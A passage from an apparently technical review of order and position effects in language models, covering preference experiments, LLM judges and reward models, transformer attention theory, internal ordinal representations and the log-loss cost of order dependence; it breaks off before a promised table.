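Buchanan and Foster also tested pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the other. Every open model chose the better portfolio in both orders, so position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons. It decided 14% of trade-off pairs and 42% of equal-value pairs. The average content preference, in log-odds, was 6.1 for pairs with a better portfolio, 4.2 for trade-off pairs and 1.8 for equal-value pairs. Order mattered most where the content preference was weakest, as it did with close multiple-choice questions.

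In Buchanan and Foster's figures for trade-off pairs, the order determined which of two different portfolios the model chose in about one pair in seven. This contradicts the statement in their main text that the models follow position only when the portfolios are identical, so that position has no economic consequence. Order can also matter for equal-value pairs, because the equation gives the two portfolios equal value based on the model's attitude to risk, and an investor who is more or less cautious than the model might strongly prefer one of them.

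The position effect grew when four of the open models explained their thinking before choosing. α rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen 3 8B it changed sign, from 0.30 to −1.14. Reasoning also raised κ in all four, so some of the increase is a general sharpening of the probabilities, but the position effect grew faster than κ. For Llama, being listed first became worth about 14 points of return, up from 4.5.

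### Stable rankings and unstable strengths

Apart from the effect of position, the models' choices were consistent. They always favoured a portfolio that was better on both measures. If a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it nearly always preferred the first to the third. This held for 86% of such trios with Claude 4.5 Haiku, the least consistent model, and for at least 95% with each of the other eleven.

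The strength of preference was much less stable. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the others. This gives no reason to reconsider the original two, so the log-odds between them should stay the same. Judging from Gemma 4's published score, they shifted by at least 2.7 on average. A shift of that size could lower the favourite's log-odds from 4.0 to 1.3, and its probability relative to the other portfolio from 0.98 to 0.79, without changing the ranking. If the log-odds started at 1.0, the same shift would take them to −1.7 and make the other portfolio the favourite.

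Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of options is relatively stable but the strength of its preferences is not, and that this affects its choices only when two options are almost equally preferred. The evidence supports this, but they tested the rankings after averaging each pair over both presentation orders, so the stability finding applies to the averages. Asking once, in one order, will sometimes produce a different ranking.

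Training can reduce these failures. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen attitude to risk, penalizing it for treating identical portfolios differently and for changing its preference when two portfolios swapped places. Its reflexivity rose to 0.99. A version they trained toward almost the same risk neutrality without those penalties scored 0.61.

### Human-written and model-written texts

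In a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five language models chose between two texts about the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. Every pair appeared in both orders. The models chose the model-written product descriptions far more often than human judges did.

Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. For 27 of the runs, the records show how often the model chose the first text. The rate ranged from 10.9% for GPT-3.5 on film summaries to 92.3% for Llama 3.1 70B on products. In the median run, position decided the choice on 40% of the items.

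Showing the texts in both orders prevents the position effect from favouring either text in the totals, but it can also hide a preference, as Davidson and colleagues pointed out. If a model's log-odds favour text M over text H by 2 and whichever text comes first by 3, the model picks the first text in both orders, so each text wins half the time. Without the position effect, M would have a probability of 0.88.

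If position decides only some of the items, it pulls the result part of the way toward 50%. Let p be the share of items that position decides, and let c be the share of the remaining items on which the model chooses M. Then

M's share of all choices = (1 − p) × c + p/2

because each item that position decides gives one choice to each text. With p = 0.4 and c = 0.9, M gets 74% of the choices.

This made Llama 3.1 70B misleadingly appear biased against its own writing. It chose model-written product descriptions over human ones 83% of the time when another model had written them, but only 63% of the time when it had written them itself. Position decided 72% of the items with its own descriptions and 26% of the others. Solving the formula for c removes the apparent bias, giving about 96% for its own descriptions and 95% for the rest.

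The value of c still doesn't measure preference over all items. Removing the items that position decides leaves only those where the model's preference was strong enough to hold when the options were swapped. Its preference on the removed items could be weaker or even point the other way.

Position effects can also vary between runs of the same experiment. When GPT-3.5 judged the same film summaries twice in one day, it chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, declares this business interest in the paper, and the underlying counts are public.

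### The first option and the letter B

According to a Columbia Business School press release, *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), ChatGPT may rate "Candidate A" as more qualified than "Candidate B" simply because a recruiter listed A first. The underlying study, *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025), used sets of items rather than job candidates. Brucks and Toubia gave models three sets, such as three lists of five countries, and asked whether the second or third was closer to the first. They drew the sets at random, so neither option should have an advantage overall.

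Their design separates the effect of an option's position from the effect of its label. The two options were labeled B then C, or C then B, and each set appeared with each label in each position. The researchers also varied whether the labels were letters or symbols, whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set, and whether it requested or ruled out an explanation. This made 32 versions of each question.

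A 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the first option in 63% of cases overall, 73% when the sets were labeled with symbols and 54% when they were labeled with letters. With letters, it also chose B over C in 74% of cases. Removing one source of bias, such as the letters, can therefore strengthen another. When B was listed before C and the question asked for the closer set, both preferences favored B, and GPT-4 chose it 92% of the time. GPT-4 had only a slight preference for the first option with letters, although the press release describes an overwhelming one whatever the labels.

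Asking for an explanation reduced GPT-4's choice of the first option from 68% to 58%. In GPT-3 it had the opposite effect.

A model might favour the first option because people often list the more important thing first. To test this, Brucks and Toubia ran a simpler experiment with single words. They told GPT-4 in some prompts that they had randomised the order and labels, and in others that they had chosen them. GPT-4 chose the first option 63.8% of the time when told the order and labels were random and 65.0% when told they were chosen. If it was treating order as a clue to what the user thought important, the difference should have been larger. Either statement made Llama 3.1 switch from favouring the first option to favouring the second.

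### Scoring each option instead of choosing

Order can affect a model's output even when the model doesn't have to choose. Developers train chatbots partly with reward models, which give each possible answer a numerical score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models with questions that listed four possible answers in a sentence. They moved the correct answer from the start of the list to the end and measured how often it still received the highest score.

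Four of the reward models favoured answers from the start of the list, and an older one, based on DeBERTa, favoured those from the end. The size of the effect depended heavily on the subject. For Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the strongest models, accuracy differed between the two positions by 24 percentage points on school mathematics, but by no more than about 3 points on the other three sets of questions. The questions all had correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the options are equally good. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to favour options by their position, but Fein and colleagues didn't test this.

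In other tests, models chose between the first and second options more evenly. In *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026), models read 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Each post came with two replies, only one of which had persuaded the post's author. The models rated both replies from 1 to 4, without ties, and the higher-rated reply counted as their choice. Twelve of the 15 models (counting three Qwen models twice, with and without reasoning) chose the first reply between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three, Gemma-27B and two versions of DeepSeek, chose the second reply 60% to 65.5% of the time.

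This is good evidence against a strong, general preference for the first place in those twelve cases. Rating the replies separately may have helped reduce any such preference, though the study didn't directly compare this method with choosing without ratings. But each pair appeared in only one order and, as in the multiple-choice tests, a preference for the first place in some pairs and the second in others could cancel out in the total.

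### Order effects in elections

People also respond to order when they have little else to go on. In a 1998 study, Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick used Ohio's rotation of candidates' names between precincts to measure the effect of name order in the state's 1992 elections. They found an effect in 48% of 118 races, nearly always in favour of the candidate listed first, who gained about 2.5 percentage points on average. The effect was stronger when the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties. This resembles the portfolio results, where position mattered more as the difference in value shrank, but the sizes aren't directly comparable because a vote share combines single choices by many people, while the reflexivity scores describe one model's probabilities. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) point out that researchers have largely assumed, without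 testing it, that this kind of sensitivity to the prompt is unique to language models.

### Error or expression of indifference

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" has no separate answer for indifference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that GPT-4o expresses indifference by answering "A". When the choice was between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when the sum was $1,000. On this reading, the model's preferences are coherent, and an experimenter should record a tie when the model picks the same letter in both orders.

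The alternative is that GPT-4o has a constant lean toward A, which affects every choice but changes the answer only when the options are close. This predicts the same answers, so the example can't show which explanation is right. Suppose the lean toward A is 3 in log-odds, and the lean toward the money is −5 at $1,000, 0.5 at $3,000 and 5 at $10,000. The lean toward A is stronger than the preference between the car and the money only at $3,000, so the model picks the car in both orders at $1,000, A in both orders at $3,000, and the money in both orders at $10,000.

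The two readings also lead to different conclusions about the options. Under a constant lean, a model can answer "A" in both orders despite considerably preferring one option, as with texts M and H, so recording a tie would discard that preference. If answering "A" expresses indifference, the model should value the two options about equally.

Measuring the log-odds in both orders at many amounts of money would distinguish between the explanations. The average of the log-odds for "A" across the two orders gives the position effect at each amount. If the model has a constant lean toward "A", the effect should be about the same at $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000. If the model answers "A" when it is indifferent, the effect should be large near the balance point and small elsewhere.

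Buchanan and Foster's results allow a rough version of this test. In Qwen 3 14B, the position term averaged 1.4 to 1.6 on ordinary pairs, depending on how the researchers selected the pairs, but the model's reflexivity score implies an average gap of at least 7.7 between identical portfolios. The effect was also larger for identical portfolios in five of the other six open models, and the result for Gemma 2 was unclear. So the lean isn't constant, which counts in favour of the indifference reading.

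However, identical portfolios are an unusual case because the prompt repeats a description word for word, and a model might respond to the repetition itself. When Buchanan and Foster sorted ordinary pairs into three groups by difficulty, the average position effect in Llama 3.1 70B differed by only 0.07 between the highest and lowest groups, compared with an overall average of 0.56. This looks much more like a constant bias toward one position. The better test would use portfolios that differ in content but have equal value, but the published results give only the share of those choices that position decided.

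A second test would add "no preference" as an answer and vary its place in the list. If the model follows order because it is indifferent, it should switch to "no preference" on the pairs that position used to decide and mostly keep its other choices. A third test would compare each option with something else, such as a holiday. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should be about equally likely to choose each over the holiday, averaged over both orders.

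Indifference is unlikely to explain every order effect. A reward model can give two answers equal scores, so it doesn't have to break a tie by position. GPT-3.5's change from 11% to 49% on the same film summaries also doesn't look like a consistent way of expressing indifference. A model with no preference between two options could give each letter a probability of 0.5. If it gives A 0.99 instead, that number doesn't measure how much it prefers the option.

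## Theory and internal evidence: how order reaches the output

The experiments so far compare a model's outputs under different orders, but they don't explain how the order of a list can affect the next word when the order carries no information. Part of the explanation is the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes the first option in a sentence differently from the second, even when both have the same role in the sentence.

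### How attention processes two options

In the first version of the paint passage, Nora has "one tin of green paint and one tin of blue paint". A model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates the vectors in a series of layers. A small model might have 24 layers and a large one 80. In each layer, a step named attention moves information between tokens:

- From each token's vector, the layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value.
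- To update token i, the layer multiplies that token's query by the key of each token j that it may draw on. The product is a score, zᵢⱼ.
- A softmax turns the scores into weights.
- The layer averages the value vectors using these weights and adds the result to token i's vector.

The weight of token j in the update of token i is therefore

Aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ), with k running from 1 to i.

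The sum stops at i because of the causal mask, a rule that lets a token draw only on itself and on earlier tokens.

The mask makes the vectors at the two colours depend on different words. The vector at "green" depends only on "Nora has one tin of green", so it would be the same whatever followed. The vector at "blue" can also depend on "green", so it could record that blue is the second colour, or how the two colours compare. Swapping the tins swaps these roles. The vectors at later tokens can depend on both colours. The model computes the logits by multiplying the vector at the last token, "is", by a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary.

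Most models also build distance into the attention scores. ALiBi subtracts m(i − j) from the score between tokens at positions i and j, where m is a fixed number, so distant tokens get less weight. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position in the text, so the score for two tokens depends on how far apart they are. The BLOOM and MPT models use ALiBi, and the Qwen models use RoPE.

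### Early words gain influence with depth

Information from an early word can reach the end of a prompt directly or by way of any word in between. A later word has fewer such routes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, calculate the effect by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers. A prompt of three tokens is enough to show it. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the earlier ones, the final token's vector draws on the three inputs in these shares:

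| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Wu and colleagues proved that the first token's share of influence approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, even when attention is uneven. Softmax can make an attention weight tiny but never zero, so each token always draws at least slightly on every token it can attend to. The proof assumes that the weight matrices stay within fixed bounds, and it covers only a simplified network with one attention head per layer and no residual connections.

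The token that wins in this theorem is the first of the whole prompt, which is "Nora" in the paint passage and not "green". To compare two options, we need the influence of every position at a realistic depth. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives it for even attention in a long prompt. If x is a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, its influence on the final token after H layers is

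influence(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, this equals 1 everywhere because the final token averages all positions equally. With two layers, information from x first reaches some position z between x and the end, where it makes up a share proportional to 1/z. Summing over all such positions gives the integral of 1/z from x to 1, which is ln(1/x). Each further layer repeats the integration, which raises the power of ln(1/x) by one and adds a factor to the factorial.

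If we count each word of the paint passage as a token, "green" is word 6 of 23 and "blue" is word 12. The formula gives them influences of 1.34 and 0.65 after two layers, so "green" has about twice the influence of "blue". After five layers, "green" has more than 15 times as much. The formula is approximate for such a short prompt, but an exact count of the routes gives similar ratios.

### What residual connections and distance add

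Real transformers don't replace a token's vector with the attention average. They add the average to the vector, as in the last step of the list above, and this addition is the residual connection. Chowdhury represents it by letting each layer keep a share 1 − α of the old vector and take a share α from attention. The influence of any position before the end then becomes

Σᵣ C(H, r) αʳ (1 − α)^(H−r) (ln(1/x))^(r−1) / (r−1)!, with r running from 1 to H.

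Here C(H, r) is the number of ways to choose r layers out of H, and each term covers the routes that pass through attention in exactly r layers. The final token also gets a share of (1 − α)^H, the part of its own vector that passes through every layer without mixing.

Residual connections make a large difference. In a model with 24 layers and an α of 0.1 (an invented value), "green" would have about twice the influence of "blue". Without residual connections, the ratio would be in the millions.

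Only the last token of the prompt gets the additional share. That token is "is" in the paint passage and the end of "Answer:" in a multiple-choice test, so the share doesn't help the second option. Every term in the sum is also at least as large for an earlier position as for a later one, so in this model the first option always has more influence than the second.

Distance decay can reverse that. For ALiBi without residual connections, Wu and colleagues show that a token n places before the end has an influence proportional, up to constant factors, to C(t + n, n) × e^(−mn), where t is the depth. The first part grows with distance because distant tokens have more routes, and the second part shrinks. The product is largest at

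n = t / (e^m − 1).

At a depth of 24, the peak is about 37 tokens back if m is 0.5 and about 4 tokens back if m is 2. "Green" is 17 words before the end and "blue" is 11, so the weaker decay (m = 0.5) favours "green" and the stronger decay (m = 2) favours "blue".

RoPE's decay is much gentler. Wu and colleagues analyse the parts of the vectors that turn most slowly, because trained models seem to use those most. These parts turn by only about one ten-thousandth of a radian per token, so the difference in decay between 11 and 17 words is negligible. This decay is probably not what makes a RoPE model favour the second of two nearby words.

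### How well the theory fits trained models

The theorem about the first token predicts that, with enough layers, nothing else in the prompt matters, but trained models don't behave this way. Wu and colleagues left this discrepancy as an open problem. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by letting the balance between attention and the residual connection vary from layer to layer. In this account, the causal mask shifts influence toward the start of the prompt, while residual connections and any position encoding that favours recent tokens shift it toward the end. If λ is attention's share in each layer, influence collapses onto the first token in an infinitely deep network only if the λs add up to infinity, so later tokens keep some influence when the sum is finite.

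Herasimchyk and colleagues compared this account with ten trained models of 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They measured how strongly the probability of the predicted word responded to a small change at each token, averaged over many passages of text. Influence was usually high at both ends of the passage and lower in the middle. They then calculated the distance between the predicted and measured influence, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means the prediction put all the influence at the wrong end. Predictions based on attention alone had an average distance of 0.62 over 30 combinations of model and text collection. Including the residual connections, with strengths measured in each model, reduced the average to 0.09.

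They also strengthened or weakened attention inside six of the models. In all 24 comparisons, influence moved toward the start or the end, as predicted. This is better evidence than the fit because it tests a prediction about the effect of a deliberate change.

Part of the pattern exists before training. In a 24-layer Qwen2 with random weights, Chowdhury found a profile that followed the formula with residual connections (a rank correlation of 0.99). Removing RoPE made almost no difference. Random queries and keys have no preferred direction, so rotating them doesn't change the scores on average. Training raised the ratio between the highest and lowest influence from about 100 to about 1,000 and added sharp local peaks, for example where one document ended and another began.

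Both theories leave out the feed-forward steps, which process each token separately, and the steps that rescale the vectors. Chowdhury's formula also assumes that attention is spread evenly, which is realistic only before training. For models with RoPE, Herasimchyk and colleagues use attention patterns from the trained models, so the design alone doesn't explain the good fit for those models.

The main limitation of the theories for explaining order effects is that they describe how much each place in a prompt can affect the output, but not which option the effect will favour. For example, if a passage began "Nora has no green paint", the word "green" could strongly influence the next word and still make "green" less likely.

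### Why some pairs of words can't share the probability

A separate limit applies at the last step, where the model multiplies its final vector by each word's stored vector. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, illustrate this limit with a sentence about a jester who has to bow first to "the woman or the king". The next word should be either "woman" or "king".

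Stored word vectors often form parallelograms, so that, at least roughly,

king + woman = queen + man.

Taking the dot product of both sides with the final vector h turns each word's vector into its logit, so the logits of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man". If "king" and "woman" both had higher logits than "queen" and "man", their sum would be larger, which contradicts the equation. The model therefore can't make "king" and "woman" its two most likely words, whatever h is.

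Taking exponentials gives the same limit for probabilities:

P(king) × P(woman) = P(queen) × P(man).

If "king" and "woman" have equal probabilities, each can have at most 0.25, because "queen" and "man" together must receive at least as much probability as those two words do. The model can keep the unmentioned words "queen" and "man" rare only by splitting the probability between "king" and "woman" very unevenly. If "queen" and "man" each have 0.02, one of the listed words gets about 0.96 and the other about 0.0004. This limit could therefore produce what looks like mode collapse.

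In practice the vectors fit the equation only approximately, so the limit is less strict than this. Chang and McCallum trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on sentences that each ended with one of two words mentioned earlier. In one example, the speaker has visited Paris and Germany and is about to name the favourite. The standard model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.893, "Germany" 0.033, and "France", which the sentence doesn't mention, 0.045. A version with three final vectors instead of one gave "Paris" 0.544 and "Germany" 0.389. The extra vectors helped much less with pairs on the same side of a parallelogram, such as "king" and "queen", as expected from the argument.

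A later paper, *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023), also eases the limit by giving the words already in the prompt their own final vector. It reports that the much larger GPT-3.5 still had the problem to some degree.

This limit makes it harder to divide probability between certain words, but it doesn't create an order effect by itself. The equation is the same for "the woman or the king" and "the king or the woman", and it allows either word to be far more probable than the other, so only a change in h can change which word leads. The word named second leads in both illustrations of the jester sentence, "king" in the paper and "woman" in Chang and McCallum's poster, which reverses the order. The numbers may be only illustrative, though, and even a real difference would have to come from a change in h.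 At most, the limit could enlarge an order effect, because a model that can't split the probability evenly may strongly favor one word in one order and the other word in the reverse order.

The output layer's limits probably matter little in the marble example from Lovering and colleagues. With 51 purple marbles listed before 98 white ones, Llama-3.1-8B gave both colours a substantial share of the probability and left only about 0.03 for everything else. The output layer can evidently share probability between those two colours, so the model's split was wrong for some other reason.

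### Order of mention as an internal address

The evidence so far concerns how much information arrives from each position. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) asked whether models also represent "the first item" and "the second item" separately from the words that name the items.

Zhou gave models short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", followed by a question about one of them. Changing the question from Alice to Bob changes the vector at the last token of the prompt. Zhou measured this change in a layer somewhat past the middle of the network and averaged it over many lists. The changes from different lists pointed in nearly the same direction, which would be unlikely if the vector recorded the name in the question, since every list had different names. When Zhou reversed the order of the facts, the direction reversed too. The average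 change, which Zhou calls the ordinal vector, therefore represents something like "from the first fact to the second".

To test whether the models use this information, Zhou added the ordinal vector to the last token's vector while a model was processing a question about a new list. Each list had four facts. One list began with Petra, who eats buckwheat, and Freya, who eats amaranth. Adding the ordinal vector while the model processes the question about Petra should make it answer "amaranth". The table shows how often the answer changed to the intended one. In the last row, Zhou replaced the whole vector with one from a different list, where the question was about a fact in a different position.

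| Change at the last token | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinal vector from other lists | 84% | 54% | 36% |
| Whole vector from another list | 81% | 72% | 51% |

After the whole vector was swapped in, the models mostly gave the answer from the corresponding place in their own list, and rarely the other list's answer. The vector must therefore have encoded the fact's place, while the models took the content from their own list.

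Sentences with two subjects show that the models count facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third person named but appears in the second fact. When a question asked about a person like Carol, the vector after the question matched the order of the facts in at least 96% of cases in all three models.

Adding an ordinal vector also worked best for the first fact, moving Qwen's answer there in 82% to 95% of cases. The success rate fell toward the middle of the list and usually rose slightly for the last fact. The vectors for later positions lie closer together, so the answer can more easily move to a neighbouring fact instead.

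Models learn this arrangement. Zhou followed OLMo-2-7B through its training and found that, after 5 billion tokens, the change in the vector depended on the person named in the question. By 42 billion tokens it depended on the order of the facts.

This is the most direct evidence that a trained model can represent a place in a list independently of the word there. A position preference can carry over from one pair of words to another only if the model has some such representation. However, Zhou's questions always identified one fact, while "She opens a tin without looking" doesn't indicate which tin. One conjecture is that, in such cases, the last token's vector lies closer to the address of the first item in some models and to that of the second in others, which would produce opposite position preferences. Zhou's lists also had correct answers and mostly fixed wording, and the effect was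 much weaker in Llama than in Qwen.

### Blocking and restoring attention

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested the role of the causal mask by giving models multiple-choice questions about a passage and placing the passage either before or after the question and options. In 21 models with causal masks, average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last. The mask could explain this gap because, when the passage comes last, the model has already processed the options without it, and only the few tokens at the end can draw on both.

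Ok and Lee first found evidence against two other explanations. Unfamiliarity with passage-last prompts doesn't seem to explain the result alone, because five worked examples in the same layout raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models apparently hadn't forgotten the options by the end of the passage either, since they could repeat them at least about as well as in the other layout.

They then changed the flow of information directly:

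- With the passage first, they blocked attention from the options to the passage and left everything else alone. Accuracy fell by 26.8 points, to 42.5%.
- With the passage last, they replaced the options' vectors in the later layers with vectors from the passage-first prompt. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points.
- With the passage last, they repeated the options after it, so that the second copy could draw on the passage. Accuracy rose by 8.2 points.

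All three results fit the explanation. The second isolates it best, because only the options' vectors change while the prompt's text stays the same. That change recovers about 40% of the gap between the layouts. The first result is harder to interpret. Blocking attention lowered accuracy well below the passage-last prompt's 54.5%, so it must have hurt accuracy in some way beyond recreating that layout's disadvantage.

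The gap was much smaller in models without a causal mask over the prompt, at 2.3 points in the Flan-T5 family and almost none in BERT and its relatives. These models also differ in their training, and Ok and Lee had to score them differently, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the explanation than the changes inside a single model.

None of this changes the order of the options themselves. The closest result is that putting the passage last lowered the score by 22.4 points when the right answer was at A, but by only 9.9 when it was at D. Ok and Lee point out that D is nearest to the passage. But a model that can't use the passage well has to guess more often, and a habit of guessing D would produce the same pattern.

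The experiments show that it matters which part of a prompt a model processes with access to the other part. The same asymmetry exists between "green" and "blue", and some architectures remove it by blocking attention between the options. The experiments don't show how much of the preference for one tin over the other comes from this asymmetry. To find out, an experimenter could block attention from the second colour to the first and measure the log-odds again in both orders.

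### Can these accounts explain the marble results?

Two findings from the marble prompts are a good test for theories of order effects. The first is that gpt-4o-mini often favours the first colour listed, while Llama-3.1-8B often favours the second. The second is that the effect of order depends on which colours are in the list.

A simplified sum helps to separate what the design could contribute from what a model must have learned. Let a₁ and a₂ be the influence of the first and second places on the final vector. Let g be the amount by which mentioning a colour raises that colour's logit, per unit of influence. The log-odds of green over blue are then a₁g(green) − a₂g(blue) when green comes first, and a₂g(green) − a₁g(blue) when it comes second. Splitting these in the usual way into a lean toward green, d, and a lean toward the first place, b, gives

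d = (a₁ + a₂) × (g(green) − g(blue)) / 2

b = (a₁ − a₂) × (g(green) + g(blue)) / 2

The position preference b depends on the g of both colours, so it changes from one pair to another even if the influence of each place is fixed. With a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = 0.4, for example, the position preference is 1.0 for two colours with a g of 5, but 0.4 for two colours with a g of 2. This is one way the choice of colours could alter the effect of order, as Lovering and colleagues found it does. The theories of influence describe a₁ and a₂ but not g or letter preferences, which have to come from training.

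In real attention, the scores also depend on the vectors of the words, so "white" in second place may receive more or less attention than "purple" would there. If so, a₁ and a₂ vary with the colours, and no single number describes the influence of a place.

It is harder to explain why some models favour the first colour and others the second. The tuned models generally put most of their probability on the two listed colours, so mentioning a colour must raise its logit, which makes g positive. b then has the same sign as a₁ − a₂. The mask and residual connections alone imply that the first place has more influence in every model, so every model would favour the first colour. Llama-3.1-8B favours the second, so either the later place has more influence in that model or the simple sum leaves out something important.

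A profile that is high at both ends could give the later position more influence if the list is close enough to the end of the prompt. Adding neutral text after the list should then shift the preference toward the first option. Some of the portfolio results fit this prediction. Written reasoning, which puts more text between the list and the answer, strengthened the preference for the first portfolio in three of four models. But it reversed the preference in the fourth, and reasoning isn't neutral because it discusses the options.

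Architecture also can't easily explain why a model's preference for one position would reverse. Llama 3.1 switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second when Brucks and Toubia added a statement about how they had arranged the options. The mask, layers and position encoding were the same in both cases, so the statement must have changed how the model used the information from each position.

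Training can determine which positions a model favors. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find an item in a list of eight and return its label. When the right item was equally likely to be in any position, the networks did better with early items, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. When the right item was always first or last in the training data, networks with a position encoding became better at both ends of the list. A network with only a causal mask learned the bias toward the first item but not the one toward the last. So the mask favors early items by default, and a position encoding lets training overcome this bias.

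Large models may acquire their preferences in a similar way, from text where the first or last thing listed tends to be mentioned next. Lovering and colleagues also suspect that the preferences come from the training data, but the existing evidence isn't enough to trace those of gpt-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-8B to particular text.

Zhou's method could at least locate the preference in an open model. An experimenter could give Llama-3.1-8B marble prompts with equal counts of each colour, adding the ordinal vector at the last token in one run and subtracting it in another. If the position preference depends on that vector, b should change by a similar amount for every pair of colours, while d stays roughly the same. If b hardly moves, the preference must arise somewhere else.

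## What order dependence costs when outputs are read as probabilities

Suppose a model gives "green" a probability of 0.90 when green comes first in a list of two colours and 0.10 when it comes second. In log-odds, these are 2.2 and −2.2, so the two-order formula gives a lean of zero toward green and 2.2 toward the first place. The 90% is therefore due entirely to green's position. Someone who ran only the first prompt couldn't know this, because a model with a lean of 2.2 toward green and no position preference would also give 90%.

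A probability from a single order is more useful if you know how large order effects tend to be on similar prompts. If position rarely shifts the log-odds by more than 1 in either direction, an observed probability of 0.90 for green implies log-odds between 1.2 and 3.2 without the position effect, or a probability between 0.77 and 0.96. If position can shift the log-odds by 3, the probability range widens to between 0.31 and 0.99, so the model may favour blue. These ranges are rough because position effects vary between pairs of options.

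### Four uses of a probability

People use these probabilities to rank options, estimate odds, measure how confident a model is in its answer, and sample varied outputs. An order effect that ruins one of these uses may barely affect another.

A ranking depends only on which option has the higher probability, so swapping two options doesn't change their ranking if position influences the model less than content does. Rankings that combine many comparisons can also stay largely the same when a fair number of individual choices change. In one study in *JEV versus LLMs*, swapping the order changed 8.8% of Jev's choices, but the item scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982.

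A decision that rests on one comparison is less protected from order effects. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four language models each judged 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed 24% of verdicts for GPT-OSS-120b, the lowest rate of the four, and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the language models from 2026 that it tested as judges, but found it in every "typed decision model", a kind of model that returns decisions with probabilities. The studies used different models and materials, so neither result can be safely assumed to hold for a new judging task.

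Estimating odds requires accurate probabilities. As *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) points out, two models can rank the options identically and still concentrate their probability to very different degrees. An order effect can distort the odds without changing which option is most probable. In the earlier example, moving option A from first to second lowered its probability from 0.95 to 0.73. A was still the more probable option, but the other option's probability rose from 0.05 to 0.27. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025), for example, treats 18 models' letter probabilities as a distribution of responses to test questions, and averages them over four orders because of order effects.

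When someone uses the probability as a measure of confidence in an answer, order matters if changing it would change the answer or move the confidence across the threshold for acting on it. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for deciding which verdicts from a model judge to accept, treats disagreement between the two orders as a sign of bias rather than true confidence. It combines both orders before measuring uncertainty, so an option with a probability of 0.90 in one order and 0.10 in the other would count as completely uncertain.

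For sampling, the damage depends on whether the order stays fixed. If green always came first, about 90 of 100 samples would be green. If the program shuffled the two colours before each call, about 50 would be, because choosing the order at random is equivalent to averaging the probabilities over both orders. Shuffling doesn't correct a preference for a particular word. Given "sun" and "moon", for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still nearly always return "sun".

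### The log loss of a single order

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate the harm from order dependence. It starts from the Bayesian principle that a prediction should not depend on the order of the evidence when that order carries no information. If a coin's tosses are independent, for example, only the numbers of heads and tails matter for predicting the next one. Reordering the examples in a prompt changes a language model's predictions, which is the objection to some researchers' view that models make approximately Bayesian predictions from those examples.

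Chlon and colleagues accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that a predictor should be judged by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A model can depend on order and still have a log loss close to that of an ideal Bayesian predictor. By this measure, order dependence matters to the extent that it adds log loss.

Let p be the correct distribution, q_g the model's prediction under order g, and q̄ the average of its predictions over all the orders. Then

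average over g of KL(p ‖ q_g) = KL(p ‖ q̄) + J

where KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which the expected log loss of q exceeds that of p. J is the extra loss from using one randomly chosen order instead of the average. It is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

For example, suppose an event has even odds, and a model gives it 0.90 in one order and 0.10 in the other. In either order, the expected loss is

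½(−ln 0.90) + ½(−ln 0.10) = ½(0.105 + 2.303) = 1.204 nats,

where a nat is the unit of log loss for natural logarithms. The average prediction is 0.50, which has a loss of −ln 0.50 = 0.693. The cost of using a single order is therefore 0.511 nats.

The table gives the same calculation for other sizes of order effect, again with even odds.

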